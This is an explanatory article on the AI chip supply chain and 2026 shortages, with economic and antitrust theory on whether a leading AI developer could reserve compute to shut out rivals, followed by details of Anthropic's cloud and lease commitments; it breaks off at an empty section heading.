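# Scarce AI chips and the leading developer: can allocation entrench a lead or limit it?

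## What is scarce, and who decides who gets it?

Companies train and run advanced AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A company's compute is the processing capacity it can use to train, study and run its models. Since at least 2023, buyers have wanted more compute than chip factories, memory makers and electricity networks could deliver, and none of these can expand quickly. Someone therefore has to allocate compute, which means deciding which buyers get how much, and when.

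Allocation matters most for the competition between AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The leading developer is the one with the most capable models at a given time. It needs a great many chips to stay ahead, but it can rent them from a cloud company and need not own the most. It might reserve so much of a short supply that its rivals fall behind. Or suppliers, above all Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, might keep any lead small by spreading the supply among many buyers to avoid depending on one. The outcome depends largely on where in the supply chain the shortage is and who controls that point.

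### From wafer to working data centre

The leading designers of AI accelerators are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Google and Amazon have theirs made mainly for their own data centres, and the industry calls these custom chips. Both also use outside help. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner on the TPU, while firms such as Marvell and Alchip support Amazon's Trainium. Design work runs years ahead of sales. Nvidia has already set its sequence of products through 2028, as Kerravala noted in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026). The designer decides which customers get the finished accelerators, but it relies on other companies to make them, so it must first compete for manufacturing capacity.

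The manufacturer is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC is the largest, with roughly 90% of the world's most advanced capacity by the estimates Epoch AI uses. It prints dozens of accelerator processors onto each silicon disc, called a wafer, and then cuts them apart. A new factory takes years to build, equip and tune before enough of its chips work. TSMC divides its wafers among accelerator designers and companies that want advanced chips for phones and computers.

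A processor also needs memory close by, because AI models spend much of their running time moving data in and out of it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. Stacking the chips is difficult, and a company cannot learn to do it quickly just by spending more. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put SK Hynix's share of the newest generation at over 95%, at a time when Micron was still struggling to make good parts of the previous generation. The three makers decide how much of their output goes into HBM and which chip designers receive it.

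Advanced packaging joins processor and memory in one unit. TSMC's version, used in nearly all high-end accelerators, is called CoWoS. Nvidia's H100, the main accelerator of 2023, had one large processor and six positions for memory stacks on a thin slab of silicon that carried signals between them. TSMC allocates packaging capacity as well. Other firms make the substrate, the base beneath the silicon that connects the unit to a circuit board. In November 2026 Nvidia announced agreements with two of them, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, for more substrate capacity.

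Making another accelerator takes months where the capacity exists, but adding capacity takes years. Epoch AI assumes about ten weeks between a finished wafer and the sale of the accelerator, with packaging starting about eight weeks before the sale.

Server makers such as Dell, MSI and Supermicro then build the accelerators into complete machines, so shortages among their suppliers delay their own deliveries. Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, an analysis for the trade magazine CRN, reported that some resellers' customers faced waits of eight to twelve months. Waits varied considerably by seller. Dell and MSI quoted one reseller 12 to 16 weeks, while Supermicro, which had taken the risk of stocking certain models in advance, could ship in about two weeks.

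AI chips need what the industry calls "land, power and shell": a plot, an electricity supply and a building without its computers. Landowners, data-centre developers and utilities control these. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, chief executive Jensen Huang said that buyers often had to secure them two or three years ahead. That month, Nvidia agreed to guarantee leases for OpenAI at a campus in Ohio, where it expects the first buildings to be ready in its fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028.

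Cloud companies fill most of these buildings. The largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Newer firms that mainly rent out accelerators, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, are called neoclouds. Nvidia expected the neoclouds it works with to grow from about 3 gigawatts of installed capacity at the end of 2025 to 8 a year later. A cloud company decides how much of its compute to keep for its own products and how much to rent to each outside developer. Finally, the developer divides its compute among training new models, research and serving paying customers.

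Whichever of these steps has the least capacity limits the number of working accelerators. If there are enough wafers for W accelerators, memory for M, packaging for P and powered buildings for B, the world gets only as many working accelerators as the smallest of those four numbers. While memory is short, extra wafers do not add accelerators. Likewise, a buyer cannot hold others back by reserving an input that is plentiful.

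### Why a waiting list gives the seller a choice

A shortage does not by itself give the seller power over who gets the chips. If a chip company has 100 accelerators to sell and four developers each want 50 at the current price, it can raise the price until two drop out, leaving 50 for each of the other two. The company sets the price, but who buys depends on what each developer is willing to pay. Economists call this the market-clearing price, at which buyers want exactly as many chips as are for sale.

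If the company instead leaves its price unchanged and keeps a waiting list, it can choose how to divide the supply. It can give every developer 25, or it can fill two orders and leave the other two developers with nothing. It can favour the customer with a building ready, the one that has promised to buy for five years, or the one that is not designing a rival chip. The company gives up the revenue it would have earned at the higher price, but it gains a say in which of its customers grow.

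Nvidia appears to be in the second position. In August it said that price increases would take effect in the first quarter of its next fiscal year and that supply would remain a bottleneck at least until the end of that year. If both statements hold, demand will still exceed supply at the new prices. Nvidia also expected its gross margin to slip from 75% to between 72% and 73% because memory had become so expensive. A seller charging as much as a severe shortage allowed should expect its margin to rise.

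A waiting list can help or hurt the leading developer's rivals, because the seller decides who gets the accelerators. At a market-clearing price, they go to whoever can pay most, which may well be a hyperscaler with plenty of money and middling models. A seller with discretion can protect weaker buyers from being outbid, or it can put a favourite at the front, and only its conduct shows which policy it has adopted.

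### How the bottleneck has moved

In 2023 the main bottleneck was packaging (CoWoS), followed closely by memory (HBM). Wafers were easy to get. As Patel and colleagues explained, weak sales of phones and PCs had left the TSMC lines that made Nvidia's processors running below 70% of capacity, so Nvidia ordered wafers well before it needed them and TSMC stored them almost finished. Packaging and memory had no such spare capacity, because AI already used most of both. The H100 was sold out into early 2024, even though Nvidia planned to ship more than 400,000 a quarter, and OpenAI could not release some finished models because it lacked GPUs.

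TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity fast. It does not publish figures, but industry estimates collected by Epoch AI rise from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025, almost five times as many. As more finished accelerators arrived, the limit in 2024 and 2025 shifted towards the power and buildings needed to run them, but Epoch AI describes HBM as supply-constrained in 2025 too. When an analyst asked Huang in November 2025 whether power, financing, memory or foundry capacity was the biggest bottleneck, he replied that all of them were constraints, according to VectorShift's summary of the call.

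Memory became a leading constraint in 2026. In August, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said that prices had risen more than the company had expected and would rise further. Martin took memory to be the biggest constraint that Nvidia had cited. Huang, the chief executive, would not rank the constraints when asked, saying that the entire supply chain was under strain and that everybody in it was running flat out, which by then included the advanced wafer lines that had stood partly idle three years earlier. Land, power and shell, an older problem, also remained a concern. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, published alongside the August call, called them the "next critical phase" of the buildout.

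By the middle of the year, financing had become scarce too. Kress said the leading AI developers were growing faster than their balance sheets and credit ratings could support. A data centre's lenders typically want a long contract with a tenant whose credit they trust, and a young AI company may lack that credit even if it has plenty of customers. To help, Nvidia invested nearly $50 billion in such developers, guaranteed leases, and set up partnerships with six investment firms that aim to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. It expected the developers that need such help to account for about a quarter of its business in the following year.

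Besides relieving a constraint, this means a chip designer with spare cash can now influence which developer gets a building, as well as which developer gets chips.

### The size of the 2026 shortage

The clearest public measure of the shortage comes from Nvidia's August call. Kress said customers' forecasts pointed to Nvidia's growth "doubling next year". Analysts on the call took this to mean that demand would grow 100%, and Huang did not correct them. Supply would allow growth of about 70% in that year, Nvidia's fiscal 2028, which roughly matches calendar 2027.

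If customers want 2.0 times this year's sales and can get only 1.7 times, the missing 0.3 is 15% of what they want, whatever Nvidia's exact revenue is. Martin started from analysts' average estimate of $411 billion in revenue for the current year and concluded that Nvidia could leave more than $100 billion of demand unmet.

Three months later the outlook had improved a little. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October. It also forecast $130 billion for the next quarter and raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from 70% to 75% (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026). With the two earlier quarters, this brings revenue for the current year to about $424 billion. The table shows the shortfall on both dates, assuming customers still wanted a doubling in November.

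| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in fiscal 2027 | $411 billion (analysts' estimate) | $424 billion (three quarters reported, one forecast) |
| Growth that supply allows in fiscal 2028 | 70% | 75% |
| Revenue at that growth | $699 billion | $741 billion |
| Revenue if sales doubled | $822 billion | $847 billion |
| Shortfall | $123 billion | $106 billion |
| Shortfall as a share of demand | 15% | 12.5% |

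The size of the shortfall depends on this assumption. If customers' plans had instead stayed at August's dollar figure, the November shortfall would be about $81 billion, or 10% of demand. If they had grown, the gap might not have narrowed. Kress said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026).

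All of these figures are best treated as rough, because they count dollars rather than chips and cover only Nvidia, leaving out any shortage of Google's or Amazon's chips. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, linked rising costs to a revised pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, so some of the extra five points of growth may come from higher accelerator prices rather than more accelerators. The demand figures rely on what customers told Nvidia they would buy, and customers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for too much. But Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the number would be "a lot higher" without the constraint.

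Even so, a gap of 10% to 15% is modest on average, and most customers could get most of what they asked for. But the average doesn't show how the shortfall is distributed. A 15% shortfall could mean that every buyer gets slightly less than they asked for or that a few get almost nothing.

### Two kinds of lock-up

AI developers and chip designers have both responded to the shortage by reserving supply years in advance. Developers reserve compute. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments, for example, come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. Chip designers reserve capacity for the wafers, memory, packaging and substrates needed to make chips. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter that ended in July 2026, mainly because of memory, and had reached $390 billion by late October.

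The July total equalled almost three years of Nvidia's production costs at that quarter's rate. About 96% of it fell due by the end of fiscal 2029, so most of it covered the next two and a half years of output. However, Kress said in November that some supply agreements extend to the end of the decade.

When a developer reserves compute, it hurts other developers, but when Nvidia reserves memory, it first hurts other chip designers, such as AMD or the teams behind Google's and Amazon's custom chips. Nvidia sells the resulting chips to hyperscalers, neoclouds, governments and competing AI developers, so its reservations need not widen the gap between those developers and could even narrow it. OpenAI and Anthropic are both designing their own accelerators, and a leading developer that hoped to pull ahead with its own chips would find that Nvidia already held much of the capacity it needed.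 Google designs chips, sells cloud computing and develops AI, so its reservations can hurt both groups. When it reserves packaging for TPUs, other chip designers lose that capacity, and to the extent that Google keeps the chips for its own models, other developers lose the compute.

A single contract can also restrict both which developers use a site and whose chips it holds. Nvidia guaranteed OpenAI's leases at an Ohio campus, up to $105 billion. The campus is to supply about 4.25 gigawatts, and OpenAI's 20-year leases keep that capacity from other developers. Under the same arrangement, the site will host only Nvidia's equipment, with limited exceptions, which keeps out rival chips and may well keep out OpenAI's own.

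## When does buying up a scarce input shut out rivals?

When a developer contracts for a gigawatt of data-centre capacity, other developers can no longer rent it. Economists call this foreclosure if it weakens rivals as competitors by denying them an input or raising the price they pay for it. A company can foreclose its rivals unintentionally as it buys what it needs to grow, or it can buy an input mainly to keep others from having it.

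Buying to deprive others is easiest to recognise when the buyer has no use for the input. In 1914 the aluminium producer Alcoa allegedly signed contracts that barred electric utilities from supplying power to its rivals. According to *Exclusion and Antitrust*, an article in the *AEI Journal on Government and Society*, Alcoa bought no electricity from these utilities, so the contracts benefited it only by denying power to rival producers.

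A developer's motive for reserving compute is rarely so clear. Suppose a developer is sure to need 60 units of compute next year and will need 100 if its next model sells well, so it reserves 100. The extra 40 units are insurance against a shortage, but they also leave less for rivals to rent. The contract would look the same whether the developer wanted the insurance, the harm to its rivals or both. To tell which, one would have to know whether it would still have reserved the extra 40 if its rivals could easily have found the same amount elsewhere.

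### Raising rivals' costs

A large buyer can gain from a shortage that also raises its own costs. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) modelled an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm raises production costs for everyone, for example by bidding up the price of an input. This increases its profit if the price of the final product rises by more than its own average cost, even if it sells no more than before. If its cost per unit rises by $1, its rivals' costs rise by $4 and the market price rises by $2, the dominant firm makes $1 more on each unit while its rivals make $2 less.

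Raising rivals' costs can be profitable at once, because competitors with higher costs soon cut their output. The dominant firm doesn't have to bankrupt them or have more cash than they do. Predatory pricing, the better-known way to attack a rival, means selling below cost until the rival gives up, which brings certain losses now in exchange for uncertain profits later.

The difficulty in buying up an input is raising rivals' costs by more than one's own. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) found that this is easier for a firm that uses less of the input per unit of output, or that makes some of its own supply. If a firm makes 60% of the input it uses and the market price rises by $10, its average cost per unit of input rises by $4, while a rival that buys all of its supply pays $10 more per unit. The firm must also pay for the extra purchases that pushed the price up, which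 reduces its advantage.

An AI developer with unusually efficient models or older fixed-price contracts would be in a similar position. Google's custom chips would only partly protect it, because more expensive wafers, packaging and memory would raise its costs too.

If a firm uses what it buys, a rise in the input's price doesn't show that the firm is overbuying, because any large purchase would raise the price. Salop and Scheffman proposed two tests for overbuying. By the stricter one, a firm is overbuying if it buys more than it would if it ignored the effect on its rivals. Suppose a leader rents 100 units of compute at $10 each, and renting one more would raise the price of every unit to $10.05. The extra unit would cost the leader $15.05, which is $10.05 for the unit itself plus $5 more for the first 100. If that unit would bring in only $12, without lowering the price of the leader's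 product, renting it would be overbuying by this test.

Under the looser test, a buyer fails only if the last unit it buys brings in less than that unit's price. Here the last unit brings in $12 and costs $10.05, so the leader passes. The argument for this test is that some overbuying may do good, because large buyers often keep prices down by buying less than would be efficient.

Both tests require an estimate of what the last unit earns, which is hard to make in AI. Compute used for research may earn nothing for a year and a great deal afterwards, so a developer can nearly always argue that the last unit was worth its price. The theory also depends on scarcity raising the price. While Nvidia keeps a waiting list, a rival may instead wait longer for chips or rent them from a cloud company on worse terms.

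### Why an incumbent may outbid a newcomer

Suppose a newcomer needs only a single block of capacity to compete with an incumbent that is currently the sole producer. The incumbent earns 100 if it stays alone. If the newcomer gets the block, each firm earns 40, because competition lowers prices. The incumbent will therefore pay up to 60 to keep the block from the newcomer, who will pay at most 40. The incumbent wins at a price just above 40 and is left with almost 60, even if it never uses the block, compared with 40 if it had let the newcomer in.

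Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about patents in 1982. They held that a monopolist that was bad at research could still have reason to outspend better rivals to patent an invention first. In the example, the incumbent outbids the newcomer as long as a monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together.

A severe shortage could reverse this. If both companies can sell everything their compute can produce, and prices hardly fall, each might earn 55. The incumbent would then pay at most 45 to keep the newcomer out, while the newcomer would pay up to 55 to get in. An incumbent that expected the shortage to end might still bid more to protect its later profits.

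Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, replied that their result depended on a hidden assumption that nobody could transfer a patent after winning it. If transfers are allowed, the more efficient entrant always wins the race. In the example, anyone who bought the block could resell it to the incumbent for up to 60. Speculators would therefore have a reason to bid, and their bids would push the incumbent's cost from 40 towards 60, where blocking earns it nothing.

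AI also has several leading companies rather than one incumbent. If OpenAI paid to keep a newcomer out, Anthropic and Google would benefit without paying. Competition among the leaders can even help a newcomer. *Entry Deterrence in a Duopoly Market* (Dana and Spier, 2007) studies an entrant that first pays to produce its output and then negotiates with two incumbents over the right to distribute it. Each incumbent will pay both for the profit it would gain and to avoid the loss it would suffer if the other won, so entry may occur even if the entrant has no cost advantage. A neocloud that builds a data centre and then lets developers bid for it is in a similar position, so developers' efforts to lock up compute could attract new builders.

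### When capacity comes in several lots

Now suppose the capacity comes in four separate blocks, each large enough to let the newcomer in. The newcomer needs only one and will pay 40 for it. The incumbent would have to outbid it for all four, at a total cost of 160, to protect a gain of 60, so blocking fails. It would also fail with two blocks, because the cost of 80 would still exceed the gain.

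If the blocks are sold one after another, the incumbent should not try to keep the newcomer out. With only one block left, it would pay up to 60 and win. With two left, buying the next one keeps the newcomer out only if the incumbent also spends 40 on the last, so the next block is worth only 20 to it. The newcomer will pay 40, so it buys the block and gets in. The incumbent can foresee this, so it has no reason to bid for the earlier blocks either.

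*Auctions with Endogenous Valuations* (Krishna, 1993) showed that the usual argument for lasting monopoly breaks down when many units of capacity become available in sequence. Deterring entry at one stage changes the cost of deterring it later, sometimes so much that the incumbent deters entry only at the final stage. The outcome depends on when the capacity arrives, the size of the early lots relative to later ones, and the length of the buying period relative to the life of the industry.

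The four-block example leaves out the value of delay. If a year's head start let the incumbent win customers permanently, it might pay to hold a rival back for that year, even if it knew the rival would eventually enter the market.

The result can also change if each additional unit is worth more than the one before. Krishna (1999), also titled *Auctions with endogenous valuations*, finds that if the final payoffs of two initially equal bidders have this shape, one of them ends up with all the capacity. Increasing returns to scale in production are not enough on their own to cause this. In AI, a small lead in compute could grow if a developer with twice the compute earns more than twice as much, perhaps because most customers want only the best model. Early purchases would then make later ones more valuable.

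Accelerators, data centres and factory slots come onto the market steadily, so buying up enough of them to block a determined rival is expensive, though buying enough to delay one costs less.

### Contracts that bind the other side

A company can pay its suppliers or customers to promise not to deal with its rivals, instead of outbidding those rivals for every block of supply. Scholars of the Chicago School, who were sceptical of much antitrust law, doubted that such promises could profitably exclude anyone. *Naked Exclusion* (Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley, 1991) sets out their objection before answering it. Suppose a monopolist earns 10 from each customer it keeps from a rival, and each customer loses 14 by paying the monopoly price. The customer will want at least 14 to sign, which is more than the monopolist gains. The customer's loss always exceeds the monopolist's gain because the higher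 price prevents some worthwhile purchases.

In 1987 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed that a contract penalizing a buyer for switching suppliers can come at a newcomer's expense. Suppose an incumbent can make a chip for 50 and agrees to sell it for 75, with a penalty of 50 if the buyer goes elsewhere. A newcomer must then charge no more than 25 to win the buyer. If the newcomer can make the chip for 20, it gets the sale, but the incumbent collects the penalty of 50 without making a chip, which is twice the profit it would have earned by supplying one. If the newcomer's cost is 40, it stays out, even though it could make the chip for less than the incumbent.

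One weakness of Aghion and Bolton's result is that the incumbent and the buyer can renegotiate their contract. When a newcomer with a cost of 40 enters, both would gain by reducing the penalty and sharing the saving. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, confirmed that renegotiation alone overturns the result. But exclusion can return if the model also includes investments made for a particular trading relationship, the newcomer has some market power, and the seller cannot prove its costs to a court. A data centre built around one supplier's chips could be such an investment.

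Take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay for reserved capacity even if it goes unused, work much like the penalty. A developer with such a contract will switch to another company's chips only if they are worth buying at full price on top of what it already owes. This protects the chip supplier from its competitors, even if the developer signed only to secure enough compute.

Excluding a rival is much cheaper when the customers asked to sign exclusive contracts cannot coordinate. In *Naked Exclusion*, a monopolist has 100 customers and a rival needs at least 15 to cover its costs. If 86 customers sign, only 14 remain and the rival stays away. A customer that expects the others to sign loses nothing by signing, since its refusal would not bring the rival in. The monopolist may therefore get all the signatures for almost nothing. If every customer instead expects the others to refuse,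 nobody signs and the rival enters.

Approaching customers one at a time can remove this uncertainty. In another of the article's examples, the monopolist needs 90 signatures out of 100, and it again gains 10 per customer while each customer loses 14. Paying 90 customers would cost 1,260, more than the 1,000 it could earn. But if 70 have already signed, the monopolist would be willing to pay 280 for the 20 it still needs, because the 30 remaining customers would bring in 300. Those customers can see that exclusion will succeed even if any one of them refuses, so they sign for nothing. The first 70 can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold out either.

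Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston refined the theory and showed that an incumbent can also divide the signers by making them unequal offers. It pays some of them well, which leaves the rest with nothing to gain by refusing. Landeo and Spier (2009) recreated these situations in a laboratory experiment, also called *Naked Exclusion*. Letting buyers talk to one another made exclusion less likely when the seller had to make them all the same offer. Among buyers who could talk, exclusion was more likely if the seller could make unequal offers.

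The same logic can apply to suppliers. Suppose ten cloud companies have capacity to rent and a new developer needs three of them to train a competitive model. If a leader signs eight, only two are left and the newcomer can't train one. Each cloud company may accept a low payment to sign if it expects the newcomer to fail anyway, because it would lose little business by turning the newcomer away.

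This fits the neoclouds better than the makers of chips and memory. There are many neoclouds, so a refusal by one may make no difference. TSMC and the three HBM makers each know that their decision matters, so they can demand full compensation. Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) themselves wrote, in a reply to Segal and Whinston, that excluding a rival through contracts with customers or suppliers normally costs too much, and that exceptions require special conditions.

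### What a supplier would want in return

A supplier that helps an incumbent shut out its rivals may be left with a single customer. That customer can push the price down by threatening to buy less, an advantage known as buyer power. The customer might also go bankrupt or design a replacement for the supplier's product.

In the single-block example, the supplier can get 40 from the newcomer. If it also expects to lose 35 in later years should the newcomer disappear, it will refuse to sell to the incumbent for less than 75. If 25 of the supplier's loss would reach the incumbent as lower prices, the incumbent can offer up to 85 and the sale goes ahead. If only 10 would reach it, the incumbent can offer at most 70 and the supplier refuses.

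So a supplier's fear of lower prices need not prevent a deal, because the incumbent can pay the supplier in advance what it expects to save. Fear of the buyer's bankruptcy is harder to overcome, because the incumbent gains nothing from bankruptcy that it could pass on to the supplier. In this example, no payment will work once such losses exceed 20, the difference between the incumbent's original limit of 60 and the newcomer's limit of 40.

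The form of the payment also matters. A high price for one block of supply does little for a supplier worried about the following years. It would want a guaranteed price and volume for those years, or an advance towards a new factory. The value of such guarantees depends on the buyer's credit, which is a difficulty for young AI developers.

A supplier that controls the bottleneck could also keep most of the gain by charging the incumbent the full 60. The incumbent would be left with 40, the same as it would have earned alongside a competitor. The newcomer would still be shut out, so the incumbent could keep its technical lead. Any supplier could have these reasons for selling to one buyer or to many, and only evidence about Nvidia's conduct can show which of them matter to Nvidia.

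### Overbidding in court

The American antitrust test for overbidding comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Weyerhaeuser Co. v. Ross-Simmons Hardwood Lumber Co., Inc.* (2007). Ross-Simmons, a sawmill, accused Weyerhaeuser, a larger competitor, of bidding up the price of alder logs to drive it out of business. Logs made up as much as 75% of a mill's costs, and by 2001 Weyerhaeuser was buying about 65% of the alder logs for sale in the region. From 1998 to 2001, log prices rose while lumber prices fell. Ross-Simmons suffered heavy losses and shut its mill in May 2001.

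The trial judge told the jurors that Weyerhaeuser's bidding was anticompetitive if the company had bought more logs than it needed, or paid more than necessary, to stop Ross-Simmons from getting logs at a fair price. The jurors awarded Ross-Simmons $26 million, which the court tripled to about $79 million.

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned this result. It held that a plaintiff must show that the bidding raised the cost of the bidder's product above the revenue from selling it. The plaintiff must also show a "dangerous probability" that the bidder will later recover its losses by using its power as a buyer to force input prices down. Ross-Simmons had conceded that it did not meet this standard. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decides Predatory Bidding Case*, a legal commentary, concluded that plaintiffs would find such cases very difficult to win.

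The Court worried about punishing ordinary competition. A buyer may bid high because it misjudged its needs, is more efficient and wants to grow, or wants a reserve in case of shortages. Weyerhaeuser had put more than $75 million into its mills over a decade, while Ross-Simmons appeared to have invested little in efficiency. An AI developer that reserved too much compute in 2026 could plausibly argue that it feared a shortage.

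The Court also reasoned that businesses rarely accept certain losses for the chance of later profits. But in Salop and Scheffman's theory, a firm that raises its rivals' costs may profit immediately. *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) had proposed testing instead whether the conduct puts rivals at a large enough cost disadvantage for the firm to raise its own price. Under that test, a buyer's conduct could count as exclusionary even if the buyer never sold at a loss.

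The Weyerhaeuser test is hard to apply to AI developers. A fast-growing developer may spend more than it earns for years, so costs above revenue would be weak evidence of its motives. If it shut out its rivals, it might recover the money by charging more for its models, whereas the test concerns recovery through cheaper inputs. The test also addresses a single company's bidding, not a supplier's promise to refuse a buyer's rivals, like the one Alcoa allegedly obtained.

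### What a lock-up needs

To shut out rivals, a buyer must control a large share of the input. How large depends on what is left for others. If a rival needs 15 units out of 100 to train a competitive model, the leader must leave fewer than 15 available. That means buying 86 units if no one else takes any, but only 26 if hyperscalers and governments keep 60 for their own use.

Buying up an input shuts out rivals only if they also lack a good substitute. A developer that cannot get Nvidia's accelerators may be able to use Google's or Amazon's, though it would have to adapt its software. But those chips also need advanced wafers and high-bandwidth memory, so rivals would have a harder time finding a substitute if a competitor bought up either of those inputs than if it bought up one company's accelerators.

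Buying up an input can shut out rivals only if new supply is slow to arrive. Based on estimates that Epoch AI collected, a buyer that had reserved all of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity at the end of 2023 would have held only about a fifth of it two years later, unless it had also bought the added capacity. Developers' shares of total compute may change at a different rate.

Buying up an input shuts out rivals only if resale is difficult. Otherwise, rivals will get the input from whoever holds it. An accelerator that runs one developer's models can later run another's if the contract allows it. Resale is harder earlier in the supply chain. For example, AMD has no use for a wafer once TSMC has printed Nvidia's design on it.

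Finally, suppliers must be willing to sell on these terms. The leader has to win over enough of them to leave its rivals short, and must pay each supplier for the business it gives up and the risk of depending on a single buyer. A small neocloud with an empty building might agree in return for little more than a reliable tenant, but TSMC already has more orders than it can fill and would have little reason to accept.

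## What have the leading developers reserved, and on what terms?

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed most of the large public contracts for AI compute. AIStockWire's mid-November tally, *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), attributed $730.4 billion to OpenAI and $671.5 billion to Anthropic. Microsoft came third with $70.9 billion.

The two developers account for 89% of the money in the tally, but they do not hold 89% of the world's compute. The tally covers only compute that one company buys from another, so it omits what Google, Meta and others build for themselves. It also counts some contracts at the maximum the buyer might spend. Whether the contracts could shut out rivals depends on what the buyer must pay, when the compute arrives, who can cancel and whether the supplier may still sell to others.

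Anthropic's terms are better known than OpenAI's because Anthropic had to describe them to investors before selling shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. OpenAI has no public filing, so most of what is known about its terms comes from its suppliers' filings and from announcements.

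### Cloud contracts with a minimum bill

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay. They commit it to spending at least $276.2 billion in total, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Amazon's minimum is $110 billion, so if Anthropic has spent only $100 billion there when the contract ends in 2036, it will generally owe the remaining $10 billion. The Google contract works the same way.

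Anthropic owes these payments even if it needs less compute than expected. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can end the contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. Anthropic can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. It may have reason to use that right, since Microsoft told investors in late October that some GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late.

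Anthropic's terms with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX and developer of the Grok models, are much looser. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on SpaceXAI's Nvidia-based capacity over terms that run into 2029. The monthly bill reaches about $3.1 billion once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. But the initial fixed periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. If all the agreements ended as early as possible, Anthropic would pay at most about $22 billion from December onwards, less than a fifth of the $120.5 billion.

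| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | How the contract can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon commits a serious breach and does not fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | As above for Microsoft, and Anthropic can also cancel undelivered blocks |
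| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side gives 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

SpaceXAI's capacity costs Anthropic about $37 billion a year at the full rate. Anthropic's minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total about $34 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms, by Sean's arithmetic. So in early 2027, Anthropic could be paying more for the compute it holds least securely than it has to pay all three hyperscalers combined.

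In October, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) put Anthropic's cloud commitments at "at least" $475 billion. The four suppliers in the table accounted for $389.9 billion of that, counting Google at its minimum at the time, $114.5 billion. The remaining $85 billion or so was with other suppliers, including the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda. But the total includes the full $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI, which is a maximum. Without it, the total falls to about $355 billion.

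### Leasing chips and buildings

Anthropic also leases accelerators, paying rent on particular machines for a fixed term while another company owns them. Its five-year equipment leases from Broadcom, Google's partner on the TPU, total $161.2 billion, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, describes an arrangement in which a company set up for the purpose bought Google's chips and leased them to Anthropic. That company carries about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion, so the lenders can rely on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's.

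A lease usually gives a developer a firmer hold on compute than a cloud contract does. A cloud company can move customers between machines, and it may fall behind on deliveries while it serves someone else. Once a lessor has handed over its machines, the tenant decides who uses them until the lease ends.

Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the data centre, while Anthropic leases what it needs. Global Data Center Hub (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic commits to the building early and to the accelerators later. This lets it choose among the chips available when the building is ready. The programme's first site began operating in 2026.

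Data-centre and power contracts commit a developer for much longer than chip leases do. Some of Anthropic's have initial terms of 20 years, four times the length of a chip lease. They include take-or-pay payments and pass fuel costs on to Anthropic without a cap. Anthropic also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data-centre company's contract to buy electricity. In Kentucky, the data-centre owner TeraWulf has signed a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts, due for delivery during 2027 and 2028.

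Anthropic's signed leases that had not yet started grew from about $50 billion at the end of 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026 and $451 billion in September. Some may never start, because Anthropic can terminate certain leases and others depend on the landlord getting permits or financing.

### How much has Anthropic signed for, and how much has arrived?

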